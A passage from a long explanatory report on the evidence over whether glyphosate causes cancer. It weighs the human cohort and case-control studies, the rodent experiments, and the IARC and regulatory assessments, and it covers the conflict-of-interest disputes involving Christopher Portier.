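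Benbrook, Mesnage and Sawyer calculated in *Genotoxicity Assays Published since 2016 Shed New Light on the Oncogenic Potential of Glyphosate-Based Herbicides* (2023) that more than 70% of the tests IARC relied on had at least one positive result. That percentage probably overstates the evidence against glyphosate, because published experiments are more likely than unpublished ones to report an effect. Benbrook has also testified for people suing Monsanto. DNA damage in a dish doesn't always lead to cancer in an animal, because cells repair much of it.

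The grades for the human and animal evidence were enough on their own to put glyphosate in Group 2A, and a poster by the programme's staff, IARC (2018), describes the mechanistic data as independent support for that classification.

### The cohort grows

Researchers from the Agricultural Health Study published a much larger analysis in November 2017 (print date 2018). It covered 54,251 applicators, 83% of whom had used glyphosate, and 575 cases of NHL. The quarter of users with the heaviest use had a relative risk of 0.87 (0.64 to 1.20) compared with people who had never used it. The confidence interval excludes the 30% increase in the panel's pooled estimate.

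This is the best single study of glyphosate in people. The applicators described their pesticide use before anyone knew who would get cancer, so selective memory cannot explain the result. They were also licensed professionals, who probably know what they spray better than most people do.

The study has its own weakness, exposure misclassification. The applicators enrolled in 1993–1997, and glyphosate use rose sharply after 1996, when farmers began planting crops that tolerated it. More than a third of the applicators did not answer the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later use statistically. Recording heavy users as light users, or the reverse, mixes the groups and tends to make a real difference in cancer risk look smaller. The researchers got similar results without the estimated data, which makes the estimates less of a concern but doesn't correct errors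 in what applicators reported.

Even accurate reports of spraying indicate dose only roughly. In one study described in IARC's volume, 48 farmers gave urine samples on the day they applied glyphosate. Forty per cent had no detectable glyphosate in their urine. The average was about 3 micrograms per litre, but one farmer had 233. Farmers who report the same number of days spraying can absorb very different amounts depending on how careful they are, which is also a problem for case-control studies.

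The cohort did contain one warning sign, a relative risk of 2.44 for acute myeloid leukaemia among the heaviest users, with an interval from 0.94 to 6.32. In *The NIH Glyphosate Report*, an unreviewed critique from late 2026, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux points out that only nine people in the comparison group had this leukaemia, and that the researchers calculated 46 such estimates, of which about two would look significant by chance. These are good reasons to treat the leukaemia result as a hypothesis to test in another cohort.

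Leon and colleagues (2019) pooled the American cohort with two others, from France and Norway, covering more than 316,000 farmers and farm workers. They found no association with NHL overall (0.95, 0.77 to 1.18) but a borderline association with its most common type, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma (1.36, 1.00 to 1.85). *The Truth About Glyphosate*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, also reports the borderline result. Here too, the researchers looked at many cancers and pesticides, so one borderline result is not surprising.

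### Why a meta-analysis disagreed

Zhang, Rana and colleagues combined the enlarged cohort with the five case-control studies in the table above in *Exposure to glyphosate-based herbicides and risk for non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (2019). They used the highest exposure group from each study that reported one, reasoning that if glyphosate causes NHL, the increase should be easiest to see among the most exposed people. The pooled relative risk was 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75), and they called the link "compelling". Newspapers reported a 41% increase in risk.

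Zhang and colleagues used the same cohort that had shown no association, but for the heaviest users they took a relative risk of 1.12 (0.83 to 1.51) instead of 0.87. The 1.12 came from an additional analysis by the cohort's researchers that counted only glyphosate use from at least 20 years earlier, because cancers can take decades to develop. With 0.87, the pooled result would have been roughly 1.26, and its interval would have begun at about 1.

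The choice is defensible because a 20-year delay is plausible for a cancer, but so is a delay of five or ten years. According to Cremieux, the cohort's results did not rise steadily with the length of the delay.

The case-control studies matter more to the result. On their own, they give a pooled figure of about 1.84, compared with 1.12 for the cohort. The average of 1.41 falls between two kinds of evidence that do not agree well, and it doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The "highest exposure" groups weren't very comparable either. In Canada the group included people who used glyphosate more than two days a year and in Sweden more than ten, while the other three case-control studies only compared people who had ever used it with those who hadn't.

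Defenders of each kind of study can point to a bias in the other. Recall bias would push the case-control results up, and exposure misclassification would push the cohort results towards 1. Cremieux tests for recall bias by looking at pesticides other than glyphosate, for which 82% of case-control estimates are above 1, compared with 53% of cohort estimates. This suggests that people with cancer over-report their exposure to pesticides in general. But the percentages would differ in the same way if several of those pesticides cause cancer and cohort studies measure exposure badly.

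A Bayer spokesman, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto's Roundup weed killer boosts cancer risk* (2019), dismissed the meta-analysis as "statistical manipulation" with no new data. Lianne Sheppard, its senior author, said it left her even more convinced that glyphosate causes cancer. No meta-analysis includes new data, so the stronger objection is that much of the effect disappears under a reasonable alternative analytic choice. Balter, who says he talked at length with both research teams, calls the human evidence ambiguous in *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*

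### More rats, and older rats again

The animal evidence grew in two ways. The first was the re-analysis of old experiments, many of which manufacturers had commissioned to get their products approved. In *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, Portier (2020) identified 21 long-term rodent studies and re-analysed the 13 that had enough detail. He reported 37 significant tumour findings and considered the evidence strongest for several tumours, including blood-vessel cancers, kidney tumours and malignant lymphomas in male mice.

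Portier is a statistician who advised the 2015 panel as an invited specialist and later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto. An obvious problem with his result is that each rodent study examines dozens of organs in both sexes, so a few significant results will turn up by chance in every study. Chance is a poor explanation when the same tumour recurs across studies of the same strain, and that recurrence is the most persuasive part of his case.

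The second was a new experiment on 1,020 rats. Panzacchi and colleagues, from the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre, published the results in June 2025. They gave the treated rats pure glyphosate or one of two Roundup-type formulations at 0.5, 5 or 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Exposure began before birth, through the mothers, and lasted until the rats were two years old. The nine treated groups and the single untreated group each had 51 males and 51 females.

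The study's lowest dose was the daily intake that the European Union considers acceptable for people over a lifetime, and its highest was a dose at which EU assessors had found no harm. These doses were much lower than those in some of the older mouse experiments, where animals ate food that was 3% glyphosate. Panzacchi and colleagues reported dose-related increases in many benign and malignant tumours, including leukaemia, and said their results gave "robust evidence" for IARC's grade of "sufficient".

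The individual counts are less reliable. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) objected that many of the supposed increases consisted of one or two tumours in a treated group against none in the untreated one. According to Cremieux, who examined the data on individual animals, 15 of the 918 treated rats had leukaemia and none of the 102 untreated rats did. Treated rats made up 90% of the total, so if leukaemia struck 15 rats at random, there would be about a one in five chance that all 15 were treated. With nine treated groups and only one untreated group, the experiment was poorly designed to establish the background rate of a rare tumour.

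The timing of the deaths is harder to attribute to chance. Six of the treated rats, about 40% of those that died of leukaemia, died before one year of age, whereas none of 1,670 untreated rats from the institute's earlier studies had died of leukaemia so young. If the two sets of rats were comparable and glyphosate made no difference, the chance that all six early deaths would fall among the treated rats is about 1 in 500. The early deaths still deserve an explanation, although searching a big dataset for its oddest feature will turn up a result this unlikely more often than 1 time in 500.

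Glyphosate may have killed those rats, but the diagnoses may have been wrong, or this batch of animals may have differed in some other way. Cremieux reports that the institute conceded that four of the six diagnoses were unclear, that the pathologists knew which rats had received glyphosate, and that the colony carried germs that can cause cancer. European regulators also questioned the leukaemia diagnoses, and in September 2026 an ECHA committee decided that the study did not change its view of glyphosate, according to Food Safety Magazine. Independent pathologists could settle much of this by examining the tissue slides without knowing which rats had been treated.

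### The American analyses of November 2026

The latest evidence consists of reviews rather than experiments. In late 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the National Institutes of Health, to assess whether glyphosate causes cancer. The department's secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long argued that glyphosate is dangerous, but the administration he serves in promotes its production. On 19 and 20 November 2026, NIEHS scientists posted three papers online, none of them peer reviewed: a review of human studies, a review of animal studies, and an overview of both.

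The scientists had at least fixed their methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick studies for their results. Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues (2026), in *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol*, set out how they would find and judge the human studies, and Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues (2026) did the same for the animal studies. Outside experts commented on both plans before the final versions in March and April.

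The team originally planned to grade the strength of the evidence formally, much as IARC does. According to NIEHS's *Protocol Development* page, the team is now rewriting the work for journals and will leave out the grading. The papers therefore give conclusions in words, and people on both sides have supplied their own grades.

The human review found a positive association between glyphosate weedkillers and cancers of the blood and lymph system. Most of the data were on non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL), but the types of NHL differed from study to study, and the reviewers concluded that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out". The animal review covered six experiments in mice and nine in rats. According to Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, the animal review reported tumours related to treatment in several studies, organs and species. The overview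 concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but noted that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study.

Supporters overstated these findings. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, said they mirrored IARC's classification. But the papers' "may be" is weaker than IARC's "probably", and the reviewers mostly read the same studies as IARC, so their conclusions are not independent confirmation. The release acknowledges that the papers contain no new research.

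In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who writes as Health Nerd (2026), made the opposite mistake. He makes a strong point that the two studies NIEHS rated highest showed no association with NHL. But he treats any estimate whose confidence interval includes 1 as showing no increase in risk, and says the reviews basically agree with him. A positive association that chance might explain is almost exactly what IARC means by "limited" evidence, the grade it gave in 2015.

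Cremieux went through the papers line by line and claims to have found at least 30 errors. One is easy to confirm. The overview says IARC based its classification on "sufficient" evidence from studies of human lymphoma, but IARC had called that evidence "limited". Cremieux also says the human review lists an Italian study as positive although its estimate was 0.30, from a single exposed patient. His post is hostile and nobody has reviewed it either, but these are mistakes that peer reviewers should have caught, and a reason not to rely on the papers yet.

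In his own calculations, the three studies of farmers that adjusted for other chemicals gave a pooled figure of 1.04 (0.90 to 1.20), and the two that didn't gave 1.90 (1.22 to 2.96). The estimates that the 2015 panel examined had also shrunk after adjustment.

### What the evidence supports now

A large effect in people now looks unlikely. If ordinary use on farms doubled the risk of NHL, the cohorts should have shown at least part of the increase, even with imperfect records. For people who sprayed heavily for many years, the cohort's 20-year result is compatible with an increase of 10% to 40%, and also with none. About 2 in 100 Americans develop NHL at some point, so an increase of 40% would mean nearly 3 in 100 among the heaviest users. These studies provide almost no information about people exposed only to traces of glyphosate in food.

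The evidence that very high doses of glyphosate cause tumours in animals is somewhat better than in 2015, because similar tumours have turned up in several mouse experiments. Most of the individual results are still weak. Cremieux counts lymphomas in 15% of treated male mice and 7% of untreated ones across five studies, but two of the five showed no effect and one used a colony with a viral infection that can itself cause lymphoma. The claim that glyphosate causes cancer in rats at doses European regulators consider safe depends on one disputed experiment.

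A scientist can reasonably doubt, on this evidence, that glyphosate causes cancer in anyone. It would still be hard to move glyphosate out of Group 2A under IARC's current rules. A new panel would have to reject the 2015 grades for two of the three streams of evidence (human, animal and mechanistic) to lower the classification from "probably" to "possibly" carcinogenic. If it downgraded only the animal evidence, limited human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence would keep glyphosate in Group 2A. If it downgraded only the human evidence, to "inadequate", sufficient animal evidence and strong evidence of damage in human cells would keep it there.

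## Why did regulators reach the opposite conclusion?

Between 2015 and 2023, four official bodies assessed whether glyphosate causes cancer, and none agreed with IARC. They were EFSA, ECHA, EPA and the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, a panel that WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) convene to assess traces of pesticides in food. IFT's *European Chemicals Agency concludes glyphosate is not a carcinogen* reported ECHA's 2017 verdict, and Trade magazin's *Glyphosate does not cause cancer, says EU committee* (2022) reported its next one. Genetic Literacy Project reprinted EFSA's 2023 statement, and the Center for Biological Diversity quotes EPA's phrase. Quotation marks in the table show the bodies' own words.

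| Date | Body | What it judged | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2015 | EFSA | Hazard and risk of pure glyphosate | "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" |
| May 2016 | FAO/WHO meeting | Risk from residues in food | Unlikely to cause cancer through the diet |
| 2016–2017 | EPA | Cancer potential, and risk from permitted uses | "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" |
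| March 2017 | ECHA | Hazard | Evidence does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen |
| May 2022 | ECHA | Hazard | Classification as a carcinogen "is not justified" |
| June 2022 | US federal appeals court | Whether EPA had justified its conclusion | Threw out the cancer finding in EPA's interim decision |
| July 2023 | EFSA | Risk from use | No "critical areas of concern" |
| September 2026 | ECHA | Hazard, with the new Ramazzini study | "does not warrant a classification for carcinogenicity" |

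Far more agencies disagree with IARC than agree with it, but they did not reach their conclusions independently. EFSA took ECHA's 2022 classification as given when it assessed risk in 2023, according to Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA Finds No Critical Health Concerns for Herbicide Glyphosate*. The agencies also relied on many of the same company studies, so a flaw in how regulators read those studies could affect several of the conclusions in the table.

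The judges in the 2022 case found that EPA had not properly supported its conclusion, partly because it had departed from its own guidelines for assessing carcinogens. They did not find that glyphosate causes cancer. EPA had convened an independent scientific panel on glyphosate in 2016, and some of its members also complained that the agency had not followed the guidelines (National Law Review, 2026). The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the weedkiller, is therefore wrong in this case when it says that no outside scientists ever review EPA's cancer findings before they become final.

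### Hazard and risk

The usual explanation is that IARC identifies hazards, while regulators assess risks. Lincoln Daily News had published it by November 2015, a week after EFSA's verdict. It explains the FAO/WHO meeting's conclusion well, because a chemical could cause cancer in people who spray it for decades and still be harmless as a trace in bread. It also explains part of EPA's position, because in 2017 EPA found no risks of concern from food, drinking water or use around the home, where exposures are much lower than those of the farmers in IARC's human studies.

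But that explanation fails for ECHA, which also judges hazard. ECHA (2022) said its committee decides whether a substance belongs in one or more hazard classes, and had done so for more than 500 dossiers. The committee doesn't estimate exposure. EU law has three categories for carcinogens: 1A for those known from human data, 1B for those presumed from animal data, and 2 for those only suspected. ECHA did not place glyphosate in any of them.

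The definitions don't explain the disagreement either. The EU's criteria use IARC's own definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence, as EFSA pointed out in its January 2016 reply to critics, *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier*. So ECHA and IARC reached different answers to nearly the same question, using nearly the same terms.

A hazard classification has heavier consequences at ECHA than at IARC. If ECHA's committee had accepted IARC's grade of "sufficient" for the animal evidence, glyphosate would probably have been placed in Category 1B, and EU law bars pesticides in that category unless people's exposure to them is negligible. This gave everyone involved a reason to scrutinise the evidence harder, but it doesn't show that the committee distorted its judgement to avoid a ban.

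### Different studies, different products

EFSA considered more animal studies than IARC. EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015), a fact sheet on its first assessment, says the European reviewers considered nine long-term rat studies and found no significant increase in tumours in any of them. They also had five mouse studies, compared with the two IARC used. Most of the additional studies were unpublished work by manufacturers. EFSA complained that IARC could have used the German authorities' detailed descriptions of these studies, which had been public since April 2014. However, IARC's rules allow such reports only if they are detailed enough.

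Both sides cited the additional mouse studies as support. They disagreed mainly about the kidney tumours in male mice that IARC's panel had stressed, which came from a 1983 experiment. Portier, who had advised the panel, and his colleagues counted upward trends in two of the unpublished experiments as replication of that result. EFSA excluded one of the two because a virus had infected the mice. In the other it found only two tumours, both benign, at a dose of more than 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Two more experiments showed no rise with dose. EFSA judged that one marginal result in four usable studies was most likely due to chance.

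EFSA's reading of the kidney tumours is more convincing. Two benign tumours at a very high dose are weak support for a finding that itself rested on only three tumours against one. But even without the kidney tumours, the case for an animal hazard includes blood-vessel cancers and lymphomas.

The difference over human studies was smaller. According to EFSA, the draft European assessment did not include several human studies that IARC cited, but the reviewers added them later. By the time EFSA reached its conclusion, both agencies had the same human evidence.

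EFSA preferred another explanation, that it had assessed pure glyphosate while IARC had also looked at formulations, which mix glyphosate with other ingredients. EU agencies approve the active substance, and national authorities then assess each product containing it. Some experiments suggested that certain formulations damage DNA, and EFSA thought the other ingredients were the likely cause. It said the distinction "mainly explains" why the two bodies weighed the data differently. IARC's director, Christopher Wild, asked Url, EFSA's executive director, to correct that statement and others in his *Letter from Dr Wild to Bernhard Url*.

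Wild was right to object, because EFSA and IARC disagreed about glyphosate itself. The four feeding experiments behind IARC's grade of "sufficient" all used pure glyphosate, and IARC also called the evidence of genetic damage strong for the pure chemical. The distinction between pure glyphosate and the products containing it does matter for the studies of farmers, who spray the products, and for some of the laboratory work on DNA.

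Because of this distinction, EFSA never concluded that Roundup was unlikely to cause cancer, a gap that neither side's headline conveyed. It asked EU countries to look further at the toxicity of formulations, particularly their potential to damage DNA.

### Portier's letter and EFSA's reply

On 27 November 2015, Portier and 95 other scientists sent an open letter to Vytenis Andriukaitis, the European commissioner for health, asking the Commission to disregard EFSA's finding. They called the decision by Germany's BfR, which had drafted the European assessment, "not credible", according to Food Ingredients First's *EFSA defends conclusion to its assessment of glyphosate safety*. Bernhard Url, EFSA's executive director, replied on 13 January 2016 that he strongly disagreed and that IARC's evaluations "represent a first step", The Western Producer's *EU food safety watchdog hits back at scientists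 in glyphosate row* reported. He attached a detailed rebuttal.

The signatories argued that the associations with NHL in human studies met the definition of "limited" evidence. They gave the American cohort less weight because it had only 92 NHL cases at that point, compared with 650 in the pooled American case-control study.

EFSA called that comparison misleading, because only 36 of the 650 patients had used glyphosate. In the cohort, 71 of 41,035 users (about 1.7 per 1,000) and 21 of 13,280 non-users (about 1.6 per 1,000) had NHL. The meta-analysis that IARC's panel had cited also gave the cohort more weight than the case-control study (21% against 15%). EFSA's argument was stronger, although the cohort comparison is not very precise because it includes only 21 cases among non-users.

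EFSA also pointed out that the same meta-analysis covered 14 groups of weedkillers and insecticides, and that in nine of them either the group or at least one pesticide in it had a significant association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Either many pesticides cause the disease, or the studies share some bias or confounding.

Most of the European experts called the human evidence "very limited" and therefore insufficient for classification. The EU's criteria have no "very limited" grade. An expert from one member state thought the evidence met the definition of "limited", as IARC did. Explaining the majority's view, EFSA said that the credibility of a causal link in people depended partly on the evidence from animals and on DNA damage, which it had judged differently from IARC.

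The most important difference between the two assessments is probably how they graded the human evidence. IARC grades it separately from the animal evidence. In the European assessment, doubts about the tumours in mice lowered the grades for both the animal evidence and the studies of farmers.

That argument had four main parts.

| Issue | Portier and his colleagues | EFSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of test | Trend tests across all doses are more powerful, especially for rare tumours | The studies were designed for comparing one dose group with the untreated group, and no valid study was significant on both tests |
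| Very high doses | A slight loss of weight does not make a dose excessive, and the mice showed no serious poisoning | Tumours appeared only at or above the highest dose animals should receive, where general toxicity can cause them |
| Historical controls | Untreated animals in the same experiment come first, and most of the historical data cited did not match the experiments | EFSA accepted only data from the laboratory that ran each study, and used them as one reason among several |
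| Precancerous changes | Their absence is no reason to discard a tumour | Their absence makes it less likely that glyphosate caused the tumour |

The dispute over doses comes closest to a real difference between hazard and risk. In the 1983 experiment, the top dose was 4,841 mg/kg a day, nearly 10,000 times the daily intake that EFSA considers acceptable for people. A tumour at that dose has little bearing on the risk from food, but it could still show that glyphosate can cause cancer, unless the dose did so indirectly by killing cells and forcing the tissue to regrow. Under EU guidance, a cancer seen only at excessively toxic doses may justify Category 2 ("suspected") or no classification. The regulators could therefore have chosen Category 2, but they did not.

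IARC's panel and EFSA both used historical controls to support their conclusions. IARC's panel argued that kidney tumours were too rare in untreated mice for the result to be chance. EFSA argued that the blood-vessel cancers were within the range that the laboratory normally saw. Neither use is wrong in principle, but the regulators did not always change their minds when the historical data went against them. In one rat study, 4 of 50 males (8%) on the highest dose had benign kidney tumours, while the normal range for the strain was 0% to 2.9%. The regulators dismissed these tumours on other grounds, including the high dose and the lack of a statistically significant difference from the untreated group.

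A committee can reject almost any small increase in tumours, because there are so many possible objections and no rule for how many are enough. IARC's procedure has the opposite weakness, since it allowed the evidence to be rated "sufficient" on two modest results for different tumours.

### One set of mice, two tests

In December 2016 EFSA gave members of the European Parliament the raw data from the cancer and DNA-damage studies (announced in EFSA's *Glyphosate*), which made an independent re-analysis possible. Portier (2017) wrote to the Commission again in May with eight tumour findings he considered significant. In a joint reply from EFSA and ECHA, de Seze and de Bruijn (2017) conceded that the official assessment reports had not specifically mentioned seven of the eight, but said that reviewers had considered them and found them irrelevant.

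One of the eight concerned lung tumours in male mice, from an experiment completed in 2009 with 51 males in each group. The counts below come from the joint reply. The last two columns, calculated for this report, show the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this far in the direction of harm.

| Lung tumours | No glyphosate | Low | Middle | High | High dose against none | Trend |
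| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 9% | 4% |
| Malignant and benign | 14 | 12 | 16 | 15 | 50% | 34% |

A pairwise test compares the high-dose mice, which had 11 cancers, with the untreated mice, which had 5. If glyphosate had no effect, the 16 cancers would be distributed at random among the 102 mice, and the high-dose group would have 11 or more about 9% of the time. Scientists usually call a result significant when that probability is below 5%, so this result is not significant by that standard.

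A trend test uses all four groups. Each cancer scores 0 points if it occurred in an untreated mouse, 1 in a low-dose mouse, 2 in a middle-dose mouse and 3 in a high-dose mouse. The 28 cancers then score 5×0 + 5×1 + 7×2 + 11×3 = 52 points. If dose made no difference, the average cancer would score 1.5 and the expected total would be 42. Chance would produce 52 or more about 4% of the time, so the same mice now give a significant result.

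Both calculations count only increases, because the question is whether glyphosate causes cancer. A test that allows for a change in either direction doubles the probability for the trend to about 8%, which reverses the verdict again. De Seze and de Bruijn wanted researchers to choose between the one-directional and two-directional tests before an experiment begins, so that nobody picks the one that gives the preferred answer.

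They also argued for counting benign and malignant tumours together, since benign lung tumours can turn malignant. Counted that way, the increase disappears, because the high-dose mice had more malignant tumours but fewer benign ones. Combining the two is reasonable and standard practice, but it could miss the effect of a chemical that made existing tumours malignant without starting new ones.

The trend test is better than the pairwise comparison for this kind of data because it uses twice as many animals and checks whether tumours rise with dose. OECD guidance, which both agencies cited, also describes it as more powerful. In 2016 EFSA defended the pairwise comparison as the test the studies were designed for, but a year later the joint reply called the choice "a matter of judgment".

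The regulators' stronger objection was the number of statistical tests in each rodent study. De Seze and de Bruijn noted that Portier had not said whether he corrected for this, and that four of his eight trends came from data in which almost every group except the highest-dose one had no tumours. A lung result with a p-value of 4% from one experiment would not stay significant after even a mild correction. The lymphomas matter more because they recurred. EFSA acknowledged upward trends among male mice in three of the five experiments, though it considered one of the three unreliable because of the virus.

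### Whose words were in the German assessment?

Critics also questioned who had written the European assessment. In January 2019 Stefan Weber, an Austrian specialist in detecting plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at the environmental group Global 2000, published a report that members of the European Parliament had commissioned. They found that BfR had copied large parts of its chapters on published health studies from the manufacturers' application without saying so. BfR replied that authorities routinely reuse an applicant's text after checking it, and that it had reached its own conclusions.

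Copying a description of a study's methods is harmless if the description is accurate. The more serious charge was that BfR had copied passages judging whether independent studies were reliable. Readers would have taken those judgments for BfR's own, when the company seeking approval had written them. BfR may have agreed with every word, but because the copying was unmarked, outsiders could not tell how closely it had checked.

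The copying can't explain the later verdicts. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden prepared the dossier for ECHA's second review (ECHA, 2022), and the committee reached the same conclusion as before.

### The reviews of 2026

The Ramazzini Institute's 2025 rat study of glyphosate reopened the question in Europe. That June, the Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to obtain the data and check whether it changed their conclusions. In December, the agencies questioned the researchers at a meeting in Parma. EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026) records the exchange.

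Several of the answers weakened the study. The institute had diagnosed leukaemia only by examining tissue under a microscope, without blood smears or tests for cell markers. It had not randomised the position of the cages. Its data on untreated rats elsewhere were pooled from the US National Toxicology Program and included animals kept for inhalation experiments. Its own historical data ended in 2008, eleven years before the study began. The agencies asked whether such comparisons were appropriate. EFSA had insisted in 2016 on historical data from the laboratory that did the work, so here it applied much the same standard to evidence against glyphosate.

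The institute defended itself on other points, saying that pathologists need to know which animals are untreated to compare tissues properly, and that the US programme recommends this. It also stressed that it had not designed the experiment as a regulatory study, because it wanted to examine low doses and exposure before birth, which standard tests do not cover.

On 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee concluded that the study "does not change the conclusions" of its earlier assessment. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that the agency promised a full explanation "within a few months". After IARC's atrazine meeting, an EPA official had complained about the same kind of delay between a conclusion and its full explanation.

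EFSA must now decide whether the study affects its risk assessment. G4Food, a Romanian news site, reported in September that EFSA had six months to decide, so its conclusion would be due around March 2027. The Commission has said it would "act immediately" if either agency found that glyphosate no longer met the conditions for approval, according to EHN's *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*. The current approval runs until December 2033.

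EPA is conducting a broader review. On 25 August 2026 it released a list of the research it had found, including studies published since its last search in 2017, and asked the public what was missing. On 22 September it signed an agreement with the US Department of Health and Human Services to share evidence and identify gaps. Mondaq's *EPA And HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership To Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) describes a joint working group that includes the institute behind the November reviews of glyphosate and cancer. EPA alone will decide how much weight to give the department's contributions.

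The new assessment is due to cover formulations and workplace exposure as well as food, which would bring EPA much closer to the question that the studies of farmers address. According to the National Law Review, EPA was unlikely to change its conclusions much without strong new evidence. An EPA spokesperson told The Defender that the agency would screen the November reviews against the same criteria as any other study (*NIH Researchers Link Glyphosate to Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma, Leukemia*).

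EPA's timetable has slipped. In the spring, *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* gave October as the deadline for a revised decision. By August, EPA was promising a health assessment in late 2026 and a public webinar in early 2027. In late November, The Defender, a campaigning outlet, reported that the assessment would not come until early 2027. At the start of December 2026, neither EPA's assessment nor EFSA's conclusion had appeared.

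## Do the accusations of bias against the Working Group hold?

Regulators and IARC could disagree in good faith about results from a few mice, but Monsanto and its defenders alleged misconduct. They said that a man paid by plaintiffs' lawyers had steered the panel, that its chair had kept quiet about contrary evidence, and that somebody had edited the text to fit the verdict. They also complained that IARC finds cancer hazards nearly everywhere and that its classification scheme is obsolete.

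Much of the material behind the accusations came from the lawsuits over Roundup, in which Monsanto's lawyers could demand scientists' drafts and emails and question the scientists under oath. When members of the US Congress repeated the accusations, Wild, then IARC's director, answered in a letter (Wild, 2018).

### Christopher Portier's work for plaintiffs

Aaron Blair, an epidemiologist retired from the US National Cancer Institute, chaired the glyphosate panel. Some accounts wrongly name Portier, the statistician who organised the open letter against EFSA's verdict, as its head, and Legal Newsline was still calling him its "non-voting chair" in June 2026. Portier attended as an invited specialist, which meant he could read the drafts and speak but had no say in the classification. IARC gave him that role because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental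 group, and IARC published this interest two months before the meeting.

The mistake may come from a different meeting, in April 2014, when Portier chaired the advisory group that recommended agents for IARC to evaluate over the next five years. Critics suspect him of using that position to get glyphosate onto the list. The group had 21 members and recommended more than 80 agents. André Heitz, an agronomist and a fierce critic of the panel, wrote in an opinion piece for Genetic Literacy Project that IARC had started the glyphosate evaluation on 12 March 2014, almost a month before the advisers met, and that the advisers gave it only medium priority. Heitz finds this suspicious, but if his dates are right, Portier's group did not prompt the evaluation.

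The dates in the table come mainly from Portier's September 2017 deposition, which U.S. Right to Know (2017) put online, and from an inquiry by Corporate Europe Observatory (2017). Both are campaign groups critical of the pesticide industry, and Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that Portier had helped it with its work.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3–10 March 2015 | Portier attends the glyphosate meeting |
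| 20 March 2015 | The panel's summary appears in *The Lancet Oncology* |
| 29 March 2015 | Date of his engagement letter with two law firms preparing cases over Roundup |
| 27 November 2015 | He sends the open letter to the European Commission without mentioning the contract |
| Early December 2015 | By his own account, he tells Commission officials about it |
| March 2016 | He discloses it in a journal article |
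| October 2016 | He sends comments to EPA without mentioning it |

Portier received $5,000 in advance and charged $450 an hour. When Monsanto's lawyer said he had billed over $160,000 by June 2017, he answered "maybe" and called it a substantial amount. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that less than $14,000 of it came from 2015 and 2016. Most of the rest was for a 250-page expert report that took him 239 hours. He had therefore earned very little from the case when he organised the open letter, but he could expect to earn much more.

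His accounts of when he began working for lawyers are hard to reconcile. In the deposition he said he had been working on another matter with Hunter Lundy, one of the lawyers who hired him, for "maybe two months" before March 2015. That matter also involved an agent he had evaluated for IARC. He later told Corporate Europe Observatory that he had been mistaken and both contracts dated from the end of March. At the first Roundup trial, in July 2018, he denied having had any contract with a law firm when he went to Lyon (Superior Court of California, 2018). He said he answered questions from people who called him, and agreed that he now had a contract for litigation over mobile phones and cancer.

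In none of these versions did Portier discuss glyphosate with a law firm before the panel finished its work. He testified that he would have considered even a conversation about it a conflict. IARC's rules in 2015 did not stop participants from working for a law firm afterwards. Since 2019, IARC has expected Working Group members to wait until the full volume is published. A similar rule for invited specialists like Portier would have made him wait until January 2017, almost two years after the meeting.

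The best evidence about Portier's influence comes from Monsanto's observer, Thomas Sorahan. Four days after the meeting, he told the company that in his opinion the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines, and that the chair and invited experts had been friendly and ready to respond to his comments. Wild adds that nobody present, including EPA's representative, reported any attempt at undue influence. Portier may still have persuaded members by argument, since invited specialists are there to offer expertise. He strongly advocates trend tests, which the panel used on the mouse tumours, but IARC does not attribute such choices to individuals.

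Critics could make a stronger case against Charles Jameson, who headed the subgroup on animal studies and so helped decide the classification. According to Heitz, he too became an expert for the plaintiffs. But this also happened after the decision, and plaintiffs' lawyers would naturally hire a scientist who already believes that a product causes cancer.

The charge that Portier hid his interest is much stronger. On 9 November 2015 he emailed former colleagues on the panel to warn that EFSA's coming verdict would suggest they had done their work badly. "I do not intend to let this happen," he wrote. The open letter followed less than three weeks later. In October 2016, when he had already sent the lawyers three invoices, he stated in comments to EPA that nobody had paid him for the comments, and an article quoted him as saying, "I have no conflict of interest whatsoever."

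Portier said in his defence that he had written to the regulators in his own time and without pay. He also told Corporate Europe Observatory that an EPA official had said he needed to mention the contract only if he was commenting on the law firms' behalf. But under questioning he first denied that the lawyers had paid him to review regulatory documents, then corrected himself when he saw an invoice for 19 hours spent on an EPA paper. He said it was a different paper from the one he had criticised in his comments, but accepted that knowledge gained from one job carries over to the next. A regulator weighing his comments needed to know about the contract. His failure to disclose it is a reason to read his later analyses more carefully, but it cannot have influenced the panel's decision, which came earlier.

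Some critics of the classification were no more open about their own interests. According to IARC (2016), the pathologist Sir Colin Berry attacked it in public without declaring that he had consulted for Monsanto.

### What Aaron Blair knew

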